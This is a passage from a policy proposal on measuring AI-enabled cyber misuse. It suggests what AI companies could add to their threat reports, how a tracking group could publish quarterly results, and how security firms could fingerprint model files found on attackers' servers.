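AI companies that already publish threat reports could add to each case the model version, the dates of the activity, which safeguards were on, and which steps a person approved. They could also publish the number of accounts they have banned for cyber misuse and the total hours of agent activity, rounded if necessary to protect commercial secrets. Until they do, the group could estimate exposure from partial public sources, as Mengesha and colleagues do, or decline to give a rate. For attacks with open-weight models on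 private machines, the group should write "not observed" instead of zero.

The group would publish its results every quarter, with a dated copy of the data, both assessors' grades and a list of changes in method. It could test the system on the predictions about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which run until November 2027. Security firms that find attackers' servers could help by recording the fingerprint of any model files and counting both failed and successful attempts.
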